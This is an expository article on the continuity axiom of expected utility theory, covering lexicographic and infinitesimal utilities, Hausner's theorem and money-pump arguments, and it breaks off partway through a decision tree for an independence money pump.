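# The continuity axiom in decision theory and whether breaking it can be exploited

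## What the continuity axiom says and how it can be broken

The continuity axiom is one of the four assumptions behind expected utility theory, the standard account in economics and philosophy of rational choice under risk. It rules out outcomes so good, or so bad, that even the smallest probability of them settles a choice. The other three assumptions are completeness, transitivity and independence. A well-known kind of argument defends each of these by showing that an agent who violates it will, in some possible series of trades, pay for something it could have kept for free. Continuity has no defence of quite that kind. The closest is in Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), and he describes it as only almost an argument of this type.

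Fishburn (1988), in *Nonlinear Preference and Utility Theory*, reported that many theorists regard the continuity axiom as a technical convenience more than a demand of rationality. He himself called it largely "a concession to our system of real numbers".

### Lotteries and the four axioms

A final outcome is a description of how things turn out that covers everything the agent cares about. A lottery is a probability distribution over final outcomes, and a sure outcome is a lottery with one possible result. ApC is the lottery that gives A with probability p and C with probability 1 − p, so A0.9C gives A with probability 0.9 and C with probability 0.1. X ≻ Y means the agent prefers X to Y, X ~ Y means the agent is indifferent between them, and X ≿ Y means the agent either prefers X to Y or is indifferent between them.

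The axioms are conditions on the agent's preferences over all lotteries X, Y and Z:

- Completeness: the agent prefers X to Y, prefers Y to X, or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if X ≿ Y and Y ≿ Z, then X ≿ Z.
- Independence: if X ≻ Y, then XpZ ≻ YpZ for every p strictly between 0 and 1.
- Continuity: if X ≻ Y ≻ Z, then there are probabilities p and q, both strictly between 0 and 1, such that XpZ ≻ Y ≻ XqZ.

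Independence is the least obvious of the first three. In the usual argument for it, as Fishburn presents it, each mixture is a lottery in two stages. The first stage gives Z with probability 1 − p, whether the agent has picked the mixture with X or the mixture with Y. The pick matters only in the remaining cases, where it determines whether the agent gets X or Y. So the agent's preference between X and Y ought to determine which mixture the agent prefers.

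An agent who satisfies all four axioms behaves as if it attached a number to each outcome and ranked lotteries by the average of those numbers, weighted by probability. More exactly, there is a function u from outcomes to real numbers such that X ≿ Y if and only if

Σ P_X(o) · u(o) ≥ Σ P_Y(o) · u(o),

where the sums run over the possible outcomes o, and P_X(o) is the probability of o in lottery X. This is the expected utility theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, here for lotteries with finitely many possible outcomes. The axioms are necessary as well as sufficient for such a function to exist, as Parsert and Kaliszyk (2026) put it in *Von Neumann Morgenstern Utility Theorem*. The function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit, much like a temperature scale: if u works, then so does a·u + b for any positive a and any b, and nothing else does.

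Continuity makes it possible to assign numerical utilities to outcomes. If the best outcome has utility 1 and the worst has utility 0, the utility of an outcome B between them is the probability p at which the agent is indifferent between getting B for sure and a lottery that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst with probability 1 − p. The four axioms together guarantee that there is exactly one such p.

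### Candy bars and sudden death

Gustafsson takes his example of a violation from the economist Armen Alchian, who published it in 1953. Someone prefers two candy bars (A) to one candy bar (B), and prefers one candy bar to sudden death (C). But this person will not accept any risk of sudden death to get the second bar. So B ≻ ApC for every p below 1, even 0.999999.

These preferences satisfy half of the axiom, since B ≻ AqC for any q below 1, but they violate the other half because no p below 1 makes the gamble on two bars better than one bar for certain.

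Suppose this person has a utility function with u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0. The gamble ApC then has expected utility p. The person prefers B to the gamble for every p below 1, so u(B) must be larger than every number below 1, which makes it at least 1. But then B would be at least as good as A, and the person prefers two bars to one, so no real number can be u(B).

The axiom is also called the Archimedean axiom, after a property of the real numbers. For any two positive real numbers x and y, some whole number n makes n · x greater than y, so no positive real number is infinitely small next to another. Let g be the gain u(A) − u(B) and l the loss u(B) − u(C). An expected utility maximiser prefers ApC to B exactly when p · g > (1 − p) · l. If p = n/(n + 1), which means odds of n to 1 in favour of the good result, the condition becomes n · g > l, and the Archimedean property guarantees that some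 n satisfies it. Setting p = 1/(n + 1) likewise turns the other half of continuity into n · l > g. So continuity amounts to the Archimedean property applied to gains and losses, with odds of n to 1 taking the place of adding up n copies of a gain or loss. The property fails for Alchian's candy lover, for whom no number of second candy bars adds up to the value of a life.

A violation of continuity need not involve the risk of death. Fishburn describes a choice between $10,000,000 for certain and a gamble that pays $10,000,020 if a fair coin lands heads before the nth toss and nothing otherwise. At n = 31, the chance of getting nothing is about one in a billion. Someone who maximized expected dollars would switch to the gamble at n = 20. Someone who prefers the sure $10,000,000 for every n violates continuity. This may be less eccentric than it sounds, since the gamble can add only $20. Fishburn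 nevertheless thought the axiom had some common sense to it, and he noted that there was almost no experimental evidence of people violating it.

The axiom has several versions. Stefánsson, in *Continuity and Catastrophic Risk*, replaces the two strict preferences with one indifference: if A ≻ B ≻ C, then B ~ ApC for some p strictly between 0 and 1. Given the other three axioms, this version is equivalent. A condition from Israel Herstein and John Milnor (1953), which Gustafsson calls mixture continuity, is stronger. It requires that, for any X, Y and Z, the set of probabilities p at which XpY ≿ Z and the set at which Z ≿ XpY are both closed, meaning that each contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its members. The candy lover violates this condition. One bar is better than the gamble at p = 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on, but at the limit, p = 1, the gamble is two bars, which are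 better than one. The stronger continuity condition allowed Herstein and Milnor to use a weaker independence axiom, which concerns only indifference and only fifty-fifty mixtures.

### The two violations that survive

Continuity fails for a triple A ≻ B ≻ C if no mixture of A and C is better than B, or if no mixture is worse than B. Gustafsson sorts the possible failures into four patterns by how the mixtures compare with B.

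| How B compares with ApC, for p strictly between 0 and 1 | What the other axioms do with it |
| --- | --- |
| For some p, the agent has no preference and is not indifferent either | Completeness excludes it |
| For some p, the agent is indifferent | Transitivity and independence exclude it |
| For every p, the agent prefers B | Nothing excludes it: the lexi-pessimist |
| For every p, the agent prefers ApC | Nothing excludes it: the lexi-optimist |

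Completeness deals with the first row directly, but indifference takes more work. Suppose that B ~ ApC for some p, say p = 0.6. Since A ≻ B ≻ C, transitivity gives A ≻ C. Independence then implies that a larger chance of A, with C as the alternative, is always better than a smaller one. Take A0.9C and A0.6C as an example. Mixing A and C each with C, with weight 0.9 on the first element, gives A0.9C ≻ C by independence. Now mix each side of this preference with A0.9C, putting weight 1/3 on the original side and 2/3 on A0.9C. The left side is still A0.9C. The right side now has a 2/3 × 0.9 = 0.6 chance of A, so it is A0.6C. Independence therefore gives A0.9C ≻ A0.6C, and the same reasoning gives A0.6C ≻ A0.3C.

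Since B ~ A0.6C, transitivity gives A0.9C ≻ B ≻ A0.3C. This is what continuity requires, so there was no violation. Indifference between B and a mixture of A and C at any single probability strictly between 0 and 1 is enough to satisfy continuity for the triple.

In the remaining cases, the agent has a strict preference at every p. If continuity fails in one of these cases, that preference must be the same at every p. Like the candy lover, the lexi-pessimist prefers the sure middling outcome to every lottery with any chance of the worst one. The lexi-optimist prefers every lottery with any chance of the best outcome to the sure middling one.

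The prefix is short for "lexicographic". Chipman (1960), in *The Foundations of Utility*, represented utility by a list of numbers instead of a single number. He ordered the lists like words in a dictionary, comparing the second entries only if the first are equal. The candy lover's list might have the probability of survival first and the expected number of candy bars second. One bar for sure is then (1, 1), and two bars for sure is (1, 2), which is better. The gamble at p = 0.999999 is (0.999999, 1.999998), which is worse than one bar for sure because its first entry is lower, no matter how high the second is.

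The same list also produces the lexi-optimist. Let A be survival with a candy bar, B death after one last candy bar, and C death without one. B for certain is (0, 1). Any lottery with some chance of survival has a first entry above 0, so it is preferred to B, even if it most probably leads to death without candy. One person can therefore be a lexi-pessimist about one triple of outcomes and a lexi-optimist about another, depending on whether the great divide in value lies below or above the middling outcome. Lexi-optimism may well look more sensible than lexi-pessimism, though both come from the same refusal to trade any chance of survival for candy.

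### Smooth values and prices

Continuity in this sense concerns probabilities, and Stefánsson distinguishes it from a smooth scale of value for sure outcomes. A person may want as much lifetime income as possible, and count every extra dollar as a small improvement, yet have preferences over lotteries that violate the axiom. In a case Stefánsson draws from the philosopher Larry Temkin, B is a very high income for life, A is the same income plus one dollar a year, and C is no income for life. One person might rank lotteries by expected income, while another first minimises the chance of ending up with nothing and uses expected income only to break ties. Both prefer the larger of any two sure incomes, so their rankings of sure incomes don't show which of them violates continuity. The difference appears when p is very close to 1, where the first person prefers ApC to B but the second still prefers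 B, in violation of the axiom.

The other source of confusion is an assumption that money-pump arguments need, which is that an agent who prefers X to Y would pay some price, perhaps a tiny one, to have X instead of Y. Gustafsson states this using a souring, a copy of an option that is certainly worse in one respect the agent cares about (less money, for instance) and otherwise the same. Whenever X ≻ Y, he assumes, there is a souring X⁻ of X such that X ≻ X⁻ ≻ Y. Without this assumption, an agent could avoid all exploitation by never being willing to pay for anything.

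Gustafsson calls this assumption Unidimensional Continuity of Preference. The name is confusing, because the assumption differs from the continuity axiom, as he points out in a note. It places no condition on how preferences respond to changing probabilities. The candy lover can satisfy it by still preferring two bars minus a cent to one bar, and one bar minus a cent to a gamble that risks death. Some agents may care only about things that come in indivisible units, so there may be no small enough price to charge them. For these agents, Gustafsson gives a fallback in which the agent accepts a small probability of losing a unit instead.

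### How a money pump works

The standard example of cyclic preferences comes from Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes in 1955, who credited it to Norman Dalkey. In Gustafsson's retelling, a university dean has three contracts for a job candidate. They offer a full professorship at $5,000 (A), an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) and an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). The candidate prefers A to B and B to C, because each step up in rank lowers the salary only a little. But the candidate also prefers C to A, because the extra $1,000 is a lot of money.

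The candidate starts with the full professorship. The dean hints that the assistant post might be available, and the candidate pays $20 to switch. The candidate then pays another $20 to move from assistant to associate, and a third $20 to move from associate to full professor. The candidate is now back at the full professorship and $60 poorer, and the dean can start again.

This version is a weak argument about rationality because the candidate doesn't see the later offers coming, and someone can lose money to a better-informed person without being irrational. The argument can show irrationality only if the agent knows all the offers from the start. But a candidate who knows all three offers can use backward induction, which means predicting one's later choices and taking them into account now. At the last offer, the candidate would pay to go from associate to full professor, so accepting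 the second offer leads to a full professorship with $60 gone. The candidate prefers the assistant post to that and stops after the first trade. The candidate ends up with an assistant professorship for $20, which they preferred to the original contract, so the pump fails.

This foresight fails if the offers come in a different order. Suppose the dean announces in advance that the candidate can pay $20 now to keep the full professorship and receive no further offers. If the candidate declines, the dean will offer to exchange the full professorship for the associate post for free. If the candidate declines that too, the dean will offer the assistant post, also for free. A candidate who declines all three offers keeps the full professorship and pays nothing.

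We can again work backwards from the third offer, where the candidate would take the assistant post over the full professorship. The second offer is therefore a choice between the associate and assistant posts, and the candidate would take the associate post. That makes the first offer a choice between the full professorship minus $20 and the associate post. The candidate prefers the professorship, even minus $20, and pays. The dean has concealed nothing, and each choice was reasonable given the preferences behind it, but the candidate has paid $20 for a contract they could have had for free by refusing all three offers. Gustafsson therefore calls the cyclic preferences irrational, not the decision to pay.

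## 1944 to 1954: expected utility with the axiom and without it

In the early 1940s, most economists treated utility as just a ranking. If we know only which of two things a person prefers, any numbers in the right order will do, so 1, 2, 3 is as good as 1, 2, 3000. John von Neumann, a mathematician, and Oskar Morgenstern, an economist, wanted utilities they could average. Their *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944) compared utility theory to the theory of heat when people had the concept of "warmer" but no thermometer. Vilfredo Pareto had pointed out that comparing differences in utility would fix the scale, but von Neumann and Morgenstern doubted that anyone could observe such comparisons, so they proposed using preferences over lotteries instead.

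They therefore looked for a function u with two properties:

- If X ≻ Y, then u(X) > u(Y).
- u(XpY) = p · u(X) + (1 − p) · u(Y).

As they noted, the second property is also the formula for the centre of gravity of two masses. A position in space has three coordinates, and the formula applies to each separately. So utility need not be a single number unless continuity is also assumed.

### Why a single number needs continuity

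Von Neumann and Morgenstern explained continuity only briefly, saying that however desirable a prize is, a small enough chance of it has as little influence as one likes. They called this "a plausible 'continuity' assumption", but it is essential to their construction of the utility scale.

Suppose A ≻ B ≻ C, with u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0, and let ApC be the lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. Because a larger chance of A is always better, there is a single p* such that the agent prefers B to ApC when p < p* and prefers ApC to B when p > p*. Setting u(B) = p* works only if the agent is indifferent between B and the lottery at p* itself.

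Suppose the agent isn't indifferent, and Ap*C ≻ B. Since B ≻ C, continuity implies that some mixture of Ap*C with C is still better than B. But this mixture gives A with a probability below p*, where B is supposed to be better, so we have a contradiction. Supposing B ≻ Ap*C leads to a contradiction in the same way, by mixing in some A. The agent must therefore be indifferent between B and Ap*C, so u(B) = p*.

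For the candy lover, the crossing point is p* = 1, where the lottery gives two bars for certain. The candy lover prefers two bars to one and so is not indifferent at that point.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern considered weakening their axioms, and two of the resulting theories are easy to confuse because both use vectors. In the main text they questioned completeness, since a person may be unable to decide between two options. Without completeness, they wrote, one gets "a many-dimensional vector concept of utility", which they found more complicated and less satisfactory and did not develop. In such a theory, an agent may have no ranking between options worth (1, 0) and (0, 1).

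An agent that violates continuity but satisfies completeness still ranks every pair of options. It compares utility vectors by their first entry and uses later entries only to break ties, so (1, 0) beats (0, 1). Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel note in *Lexicographic choice under uncertainty* that von Neumann and Morgenstern mentioned this lexicographic kind of utility in the appendix on the axioms that they added to the 1947 edition of their book. Herzberg (2009), in *Elementary non-Archimedean utility theory*, likewise credits them with recognising that utilities could violate the Archimedean property. Fishburn (1989), in *Retrospective on the Utility Theory of von Neumann and Morgenstern*, reviewed what the book's three editions say about utility, partly because misleading statements about the theory kept appearing.

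### Hausner's theorem

Melvin Hausner worked out the theory without continuity in a paper called "Multidimensional utilities", which appeared in 1954 in the volume *Decision Processes*. His theorem says that an agent's preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence if and only if there is a function u from outcomes to vectors such that X ≿ Y exactly when

Σ P_X(o) · u(o) ≥ Σ P_Y(o) · u(o),

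where ≥ now compares vectors lexicographically, and each entry of a vector is a tier. The formula is the one from the ordinary theorem, so an agent who violates only continuity still weighs outcomes by their probabilities and still maximises expected utility.

Hausner's theorem needs a form of independence that covers indifference as well as strict preference: X ≿ Y if and only if XpZ ≿ YpZ. The version for strict preference implies this form when continuity is also assumed, but not otherwise. For example, someone might first minimise the probability of death, be indifferent between tea and coffee when there is no risk of death, and prefer the higher chance of tea when two lotteries carry the same positive risk of death. This person satisfies the strict version, but mixing tea and coffee with the same chance of death turns indifference into a preference for tea. No vector utility can represent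 these preferences, because tea and coffee would need the same vector, and the two mixtures would then have the same vector too.

The idea of the proof is easiest to see with finitely many outcomes. Write the difference X − Y between two lotteries as a list of changes in probability, one for each outcome. Independence implies that the preference between X and Y depends only on this list. Suppose X − Y and X′ − Y′ are the same list. Then X½Y′ and X′½Y are the same lottery. If X ≻ Y, independence gives X½Y′ ≻ Y½Y′, or equivalently X′½Y ≻ Y′½Y. Removing the shared half, Y, leaves X′ ≻ Y′. A similar argument shows that multiplying the list by a positive number doesn't change the preference.

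Every change in probabilities is therefore good, bad or neutral, whichever lottery the agent starts from. By transitivity, two good changes add up to a good change. The good changes form a convex cone with its tip at the point of no change, and the bad changes form the same cone reflected through that point. A flat boundary separates the two cones, so that every change strictly on one side is good and every change strictly on the other is bad. A change's distance from the boundary, positive on the good side and negative on the bad side, gives the first entry of the utility vector.

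With continuity, all changes that lie exactly on the boundary are neutral, so the first entry is the whole utility. Without continuity, some of them can be good and others bad. The boundary has one dimension fewer than the space it divides, and the same argument works inside it to produce a second entry. Repeating the argument may produce a third, and so on until only neutral changes remain.

The candy lover faces three outcomes, so the possible changes in their probabilities form a plane. The boundary between good and bad changes is the line of changes that leave the probability of death the same. Changes on one side of the line lower that probability and are good. Continuity would require indifference to every change on the line, but the candy lover counts those that make candy more likely as good and those that make it less likely as bad.

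### How many tiers

With n outcomes, the changes in probability must sum to zero, which leaves n − 1 dimensions. So n − 1 tiers are always enough, and an agent who faces only three outcomes needs at most two.

Infinitely many outcomes may require infinitely many tiers. Suppose there is an endless list of catastrophes, each infinitely worse than the next. An agent who compares lotteries by the probability of the first catastrophe, then by the probability of the second, and so on, needs a tier for each. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) states Hausner's theorem using vectors with finitely many entries, which is too strong for cases like this one. Its summary of the theorem correctly allows vectors of arbitrary dimension.

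Herzberg gives a condition under which finitely many tiers are enough even when there are infinitely many outcomes. Continuity must hold for all lotteries over the ordinary outcomes, which are all the outcomes except n special ones, ranked from least to most important. Any chance of a special outcome, however small, must also outweigh everything that the ordinary outcomes and the lower-ranked special outcomes can offer. If both requirements are met, n + 1 tiers represent the preferences.

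His proof is short and uses the ordinary von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem as its first step. That theorem supplies a real-valued utility for the ordinary outcomes. He then adds the special outcomes one at a time. If U is the utility built so far and S is the next special outcome, a lottery that gives S with probability p and otherwise gives Y gets the vector

(p, (1 − p) · U(Y)).

If two lotteries have different values of p, independence cancels the chance of S that they share, and the lottery with the larger p is preferred because it has some chance of S left over. If they have the same p, independence cancels S entirely, and U already ranks what remains.

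Robert Thrall's paper on applications of the theory directly follows Hausner's in *Decision Processes*, and Herzberg refers his readers to it for examples. Herzberg himself mentions military strategy, where a commander might risk nearly everything to win the war and all supplies to conserve manpower. With victory and manpower as the two special outcomes, these preferences require three tiers. The commander would then prefer a plan with a 31% chance of victory to one with a 30% chance, whatever happens to the troops, which gives some reason to doubt that many commanders have exactly these preferences.

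The special outcomes in Herzberg's theorem are all good. Shakerinava and colleagues show that two tiers of utility are enough when a single outcome is infinitely bad and continuity holds among the others. Plotted in the plane, the utilities of the ordinary outcomes lie on a straight line, and the utility of the infinitely bad one lies off it.

### The candy lover in two tiers

Let two bars (A) have utility (0, 2), one bar (B) utility (0, 1) and death (C) utility (−1, 0). The first entry concerns survival and the second candy. The expected vector of the gamble ApC is

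p · (0, 2) + (1 − p) · (−1, 0) = (p − 1, 2p).

One bar for certain is (0, 1). For every p below 1, the gamble's first entry is negative, so the gamble ranks below the certain bar regardless of its second entry, 2p.

| Probability p of two bars | Expected vector of ApC | Against one bar, (0, 1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | (−0.5, 1) | Worse |
| 0.99 | (−0.01, 1.98) | Worse |
| 0.999999 | (−0.000001, 1.999998) | Worse |
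| 1 | (0, 2) | Better |

If two gambles both carry a one-in-a-million risk of death, the candy lover compares them on the second tier and takes the one with more expected candy.

Suppose someone tries to get the same preferences from a single real-valued utility. The zero and the unit are free, so let two bars be 2 and one bar be 1, and call the utility of death −W. A gamble with a risk r of death and two bars otherwise has expected utility

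2(1 − r) − rW = 2 − r(W + 2).

This is greater than 1 whenever r is less than 1/(W + 2). If W is a billion, the agent accepts a one-in-two-billion risk of death for the second bar. A larger W makes the acceptable risk smaller, but no real number W makes it zero.

The vectors are not unique. Preferences stay the same if we multiply an entry by a positive number, add a constant to it, or add any multiple of an earlier entry to it, as long as we make the same change in every vector. Death could be (−0.001, 0) or even (−1, 1000), which gives it the same second entry as a thousand candy bars. The second entry matters only when two lotteries have the same probability of death, so the 1000 contributes equally to both and cancels. The numbers therefore contain no exchange rate between life and candy. Adding a multiple of the second entry to the first would create one, and the theorem doesn't allow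 it.

For the lexi-optimist, who prefers any chance of the best outcome to a sure middling one, the same calculation runs the other way. Let A be a cure for a fatal illness, B death after one day of pain and C death after two days of pain, with utilities (1, 0), (0, −1) and (0, −2). A treatment cures with probability p and otherwise adds a day of pain. Its expected vector is

p · (1, 0) + (1 − p) · (0, −2) = (p, −2(1 − p)).

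The first entry is above zero for every positive p, so the patient prefers the treatment to B even if it works only once in a billion cases. The patient's vectors are the candy lover's multiplied by −1, with the best and worst outcomes swapped.

Herzberg's main historical example, Pascal's wager, also has this form. A person chooses between seeking the Christian God and atheism. Seeking God leads to salvation with some positive probability, and salvation is infinitely good, so a person with these preferences would seek God however small that probability is.

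### Infinitesimal utilities

The same preferences can also be described with utility as a single number if the number system is enlarged to include infinitesimals. An infinitesimal is a positive number smaller than 1/n for every positive whole number n. No positive real number is that small, but the hyperreal numbers of Abraham Robinson's nonstandard analysis include both infinitesimals and the reals, and they follow the ordinary rules of arithmetic.

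Let ε be an infinitesimal and replace each vector (x, y) with the number x + yε. Two bars become 2ε, one bar becomes ε and death becomes −1. The gamble ApC has expected utility

2pε − (1 − p).

For any real p below 1, the loss 1 − p is a positive real number, and 2pε is too small to make up for it. The gamble's expected utility is negative and the sure bar's is positive, so the candy lover keeps the bar.

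Herzberg instead represents the hierarchy with infinite numbers, giving his special outcomes the utilities I, I², I³ and so on, where I is an infinite hyperreal. Dividing the candy lover's utilities by ε also gives an infinite utility. The bars are then worth 2 and 1, and death is worth −I, where I = 1/ε. So whether death is infinitely bad or candy is infinitesimally good depends only on the choice of unit.

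If death has a utility of −I, a gamble with a 1% risk of death has an expected loss of I/100 and one with a 99% risk has an expected loss of 99I/100, so an agent who has to take one of them has a reason to pick the safer. Adding −∞ to the real numbers and using it as the utility of death would remove that reason. Because −∞ multiplied by any positive probability is still −∞, the two gambles would be equally bad.

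Infinitesimals also show how much the candy example depends on lotteries having real probabilities. Suppose a lottery could offer two candy bars with an infinitesimal risk r of death. The candy lover would be indifferent between this lottery and the sure bar if 2(1 − r)ε − r = ε, which gives r = ε/(1 + 2ε). This risk exactly balances the second candy bar, but it is smaller than any positive real probability, so no ordinary lottery can contain it.

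### Debreu's example

In 1954, the economist Gérard Debreu published a well-known result about lexicographic preferences in the same volume as Hausner's paper. It concerns choices without risk. The agent ranks pairs (x, y) of real numbers, such as amounts of two goods, lexicographically. Debreu showed that no real-valued function U ranks all the pairs in this order.

The proof assumes that a utility function U represents the ordering and derives a contradiction. For each x, the pair (x, 1) is better than (x, 0), so U(x, 1) must be greater than U(x, 0), and there is a rational number between them. If x′ is larger than x, then (x′, 0) is better than (x, 1), so the gap for x′ lies entirely above the gap for x. Different values of x therefore require different rational numbers, which is impossible because there are uncountably many real numbers x and only countably many rationals.

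Debreu's result requires uncountably many options. If both amounts had to be rational numbers, there would be only countably many pairs, and some function would rank them correctly. The numbers 3, 2 and 1 correctly rank the candy lover's three sure outcomes. Real-valued utilities fail to represent the candy lover's preferences only when lotteries are included and the utility of a lottery must be the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities. The same is true of the person in Stefánsson's income example.

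Debreu also used the word "continuity" for a different condition. In his positive theorem, it means that the bundles at least as good as any given bundle form a closed set, and so do the bundles at most as good. This condition concerns bundles that contain similar amounts of each good, and does not involve mixing probabilities. The utility function in his theorem only ranks bundles, so its averages have no meaning.

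His argument does apply to the candy lover when all the lotteries are considered. For every risk of death below 1, there is a lottery with that risk and two bars otherwise, and a worse one with that risk and one bar otherwise. Both are better than any lottery with a higher risk. These pairs form the same arrangement of uncountably many separate gaps. So no function from lotteries to real numbers can represent these preferences, even if it doesn't have to be an expected utility.

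### Games, beliefs and power series

Thrall thought that utilities without the Archimedean property were perfectly satisfactory for game theory, but Fishburn (1971), in *On the Foundations of Game Theory*, found a serious difficulty with them. If two players with opposed interests have finitely many strategies and can randomise, a game with ordinary utilities always has an equilibrium, which is a pair of strategies such that neither player gains by changing theirs alone. With lexicographic utilities, the game may have no equilibrium.

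A small game shows the problem. An attacker can attack or wait, and a defender can watch or rest. An attack succeeds only if the defender rests, and both players care about this above all. Attacking and watching each take a little effort, which the players try to avoid only when their choice doesn't affect the chance of a successful attack. If the defender rests with any positive probability, the attacker's best reply is to attack for certain. The defender should then watch for certain. But an attack can't succeed against a defender who always watches, so the attacker should save the effort and wait. If the attacker always waits, the defender should save the effort and rest, and then the attacker should attack again.

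If success is instead worth a finite amount W greater than 1, and attacking or defending lowers a player's payoff by 1, the game has an equilibrium in which the attacker attacks with probability 1/W and the defender rests with the same probability. Both probabilities shrink towards zero as W grows. With lexicographic utilities, the equilibrium would need an infinitesimal probability, which no randomisation with real-valued probabilities can provide.

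Fishburn later wrote the standard reference on this literature, a 1982 book on expected utility that includes a chapter on the lexicographic version. Shakerinava and colleagues still call it the comprehensive account.

The tiers so far have all been in the agent's values, but *Lexicographic probabilities and choice under uncertainty* (Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel, 1991) puts them in the agent's beliefs. The agent has ordinary real-valued utilities but a ranked list of probability distributions. It first compares options by expected utility under the first distribution, and uses the second only to break ties. It can therefore regard a die as infinitely more likely to land on a face than to balance on an edge, without ruling out the edge.

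Halpern's *Lexicographic probability, conditional probability, and nonstandard probability* gives an example with two states, such as the two sides of a coin. The first distribution gives heads and tails probability ½ each, and the second gives heads probability 1. A bet that pays 1 on heads has expected values (½, 1), and a bet that pays 1 on tails has (½, 0). The first values tie, so the agent compares the second values and prefers to bet on heads. But if the prize for tails rises to any r above 1, the bet on tails has expected values (r/2, 0), and the agent prefers it. The agent considers heads more likely, but by so little that any increase in the prize for tails outweighs the difference.

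These preferences violate continuity although every prize has a real-valued utility. A bet of 2 on tails is better than a bet of 1 on heads, which is better than a bet of 1 on tails. A lottery that gives the best of these bets with probability p and the worst otherwise has the expected values ((1 + p)/2, 0). It beats the middle bet, whose expected values are (½, 1), for every positive p, as in the lexi-optimist's preferences.

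Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel had two reasons for wanting such beliefs. The first was the principle that an agent should prefer an option that is at least as good as another in every state and better in some state. An agent who maximises ordinary expected utility is indifferent between the two options if they differ only in states with probability zero, but a second distribution can break the tie. The second reason was that an agent who learns something that had probability zero can't update in the usual way, because that would mean dividing by zero. With a ranked list, the agent drops the distributions that gave the event probability zero and updates the rest. This matters in games because players need to know what they would believe after a move they were sure would not happen. A companion paper, *Lexicographic Probabilities* (Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel, 1991), used these beliefs to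 characterise perfect and proper equilibrium, two stricter versions of Nash equilibrium.

An infinitesimal ε again lets us describe the list of two distributions μ₀ and μ₁ as a single distribution, μ₀ + εμ₁, rescaled so that the total is 1. Halpern proved that if there are finitely many states, the two approaches can produce exactly the same rankings of real-valued bets. With infinitely many states, infinitesimal probabilities can produce some rankings that no list of distributions can. *When No Price Is Right* (2022) uses nonstandard numbers because they cover every lexicographic case and others as well.

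Pedersen and Alexander (2025), in *Formal Power Series Representations in Probability and Expected Utility Theory*, combine the vectors and the infinitesimals. Their utilities are sums of powers of ε with real coefficients, and the sign of a sum is the sign of its first nonzero coefficient, starting from the lowest power. For the candy lover, two bars have utility 0 + 2ε, one bar has 0 + 1ε and death has −1 + 0ε. Their coefficients, (0, 2), (0, 1) and (−1, 0), are the vectors in Hausner's representation. Unlike vectors, these sums can be multiplied and divided by one another, so they can serve as probabilities as well as utilities.

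The exponents need not be whole numbers, and a sum can have infinitely many terms, provided that any selection of its terms includes one with the lowest exponent. Pedersen and Alexander prove that such sums can represent any totally ordered linear space, which is a space whose elements can be added, scaled and ranked consistently. The changes in probability in Hausner's proof form such a space if neutral changes are treated as zero. If 0 is the only exponent allowed, the sums are real numbers, and the result reduces to a theorem Otto Hölder published in 1901 about quantities none of which is infinitely small compared with another.

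## 1955 to 1998: exploitation arguments for the other axioms

Hausner's theorem describes agents who satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to satisfy them. A year later, Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955) offered an argument of that kind in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I*, which sought formal conditions on rational preference comparable to those that logic places on rational belief. Their example was the job candidate with cyclic preferences among three professorships, whom they called Mr. S. They held that a rational choice is one to which the agent prefers no alternative. Mr. S. can't make such a choice, because whichever contract he picks, he prefers one of the others.

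The trades came afterwards, as an illustration. The original story ends before Mr. S. pays for the third exchange. Gustafsson thinks it is unclear whether the story was meant to show that Mr. S. pays for something he could have kept for free, or only that he would regret any choice.

Davidson and colleagues also used trades to argue that indifference should be transitive. Suppose someone prefers the first item in a long series to the last, but is indifferent between each item and the next. They will swap the first for the second, the second for the third, and so on until they have the last item, though each swap seemed equal. Frank Ramsey had made a similar argument about beliefs in work published in 1931. He argued that if someone's degrees of belief violate the laws of probability, a bookmaker can sell them bets that together lose money whatever happens. The name "money pump" dates from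 1965.

Someone can also violate transitivity without a cycle of strict preferences, by preferring A to B and B to C but being indifferent between A and C. The philosopher Edward McClennen turned such cases into cycles by subtracting a small amount of money. Let A⁻ be A minus a cent, and suppose the person still prefers A⁻ to B. Since they are indifferent between A and C, they should prefer C to A⁻. Their preferences then form the cycle B ≻ C ≻ A⁻ ≻ B, so the money pump for cycles applies.

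Gustafsson admits that the step from C ~ A to C ≻ A⁻ already assumes some transitivity, so he gives a second argument, which uses three gambles on the same die:

| Gamble | 1 or 2 | 3 or 4 | 5 or 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | A | B | C |
| Second | B | C | A |
| Third | C | A | B |

The first gamble gives something at least as good as the second whatever the die shows, and something better if it shows 1 or 2. So the agent should prefer the first to the second. For the same reason, the agent should prefer the second to the third and the third to the first, which is a cycle.

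### A money pump for independence

An agent may prefer $1 million for certain (A) to a coin toss for $3 million (B), because the coin toss might leave it with nothing (C). The same agent may prefer a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million, because either gamble might leave it with nothing and $3 million is the bigger prize. With p = 2/3, the gamble for $1 million is ApC and the gamble for $3 million is BpC. So A ≻ B but BpC ≻ ApC, which violates independence.

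The simplest way to exploit this agent is to charge it before and after the chance event. Suppose the agent holds ApC, a ticket that pays $1 million if a die lands on 1 to 4. It pays $100 to exchange the ticket for BpC, which gives it the coin toss on the same numbers. If the die then lands on 1 to 4, the agent pays another $100 to exchange the coin toss for $1 million. It has spent $200 to get what the original ticket would have paid. If the die lands on 5 or 6, the agent has lost $100.

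But an agent who knows about both offers will refuse the first. It can predict that it would make the second exchange, so the first exchange would just lead back to ApC with less money. As with the cyclic preferences, a different order of offers gets around this. In Gustafsson's version, which he traces to a 1988 article by the economist Peter Hammond among others, the agent starts with BpC:

```
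Offer 1: pay $100 to receive no further offers?
|
+-- Yes --> die lands on 1-4: coin toss for $3M, minus $100   (B⁻)
|           die lands on 5-6: nothing, minus $100             (C⁻)
|
+-- No ---> die lands on 1-4: Offer 2: swap coin toss for $1M?
            |                 +-- Yes: $1M                    (A)
            |                 +-- No:  coin toss for $3M      (B)
            die lands on 5-6: nothing                         (C)
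```

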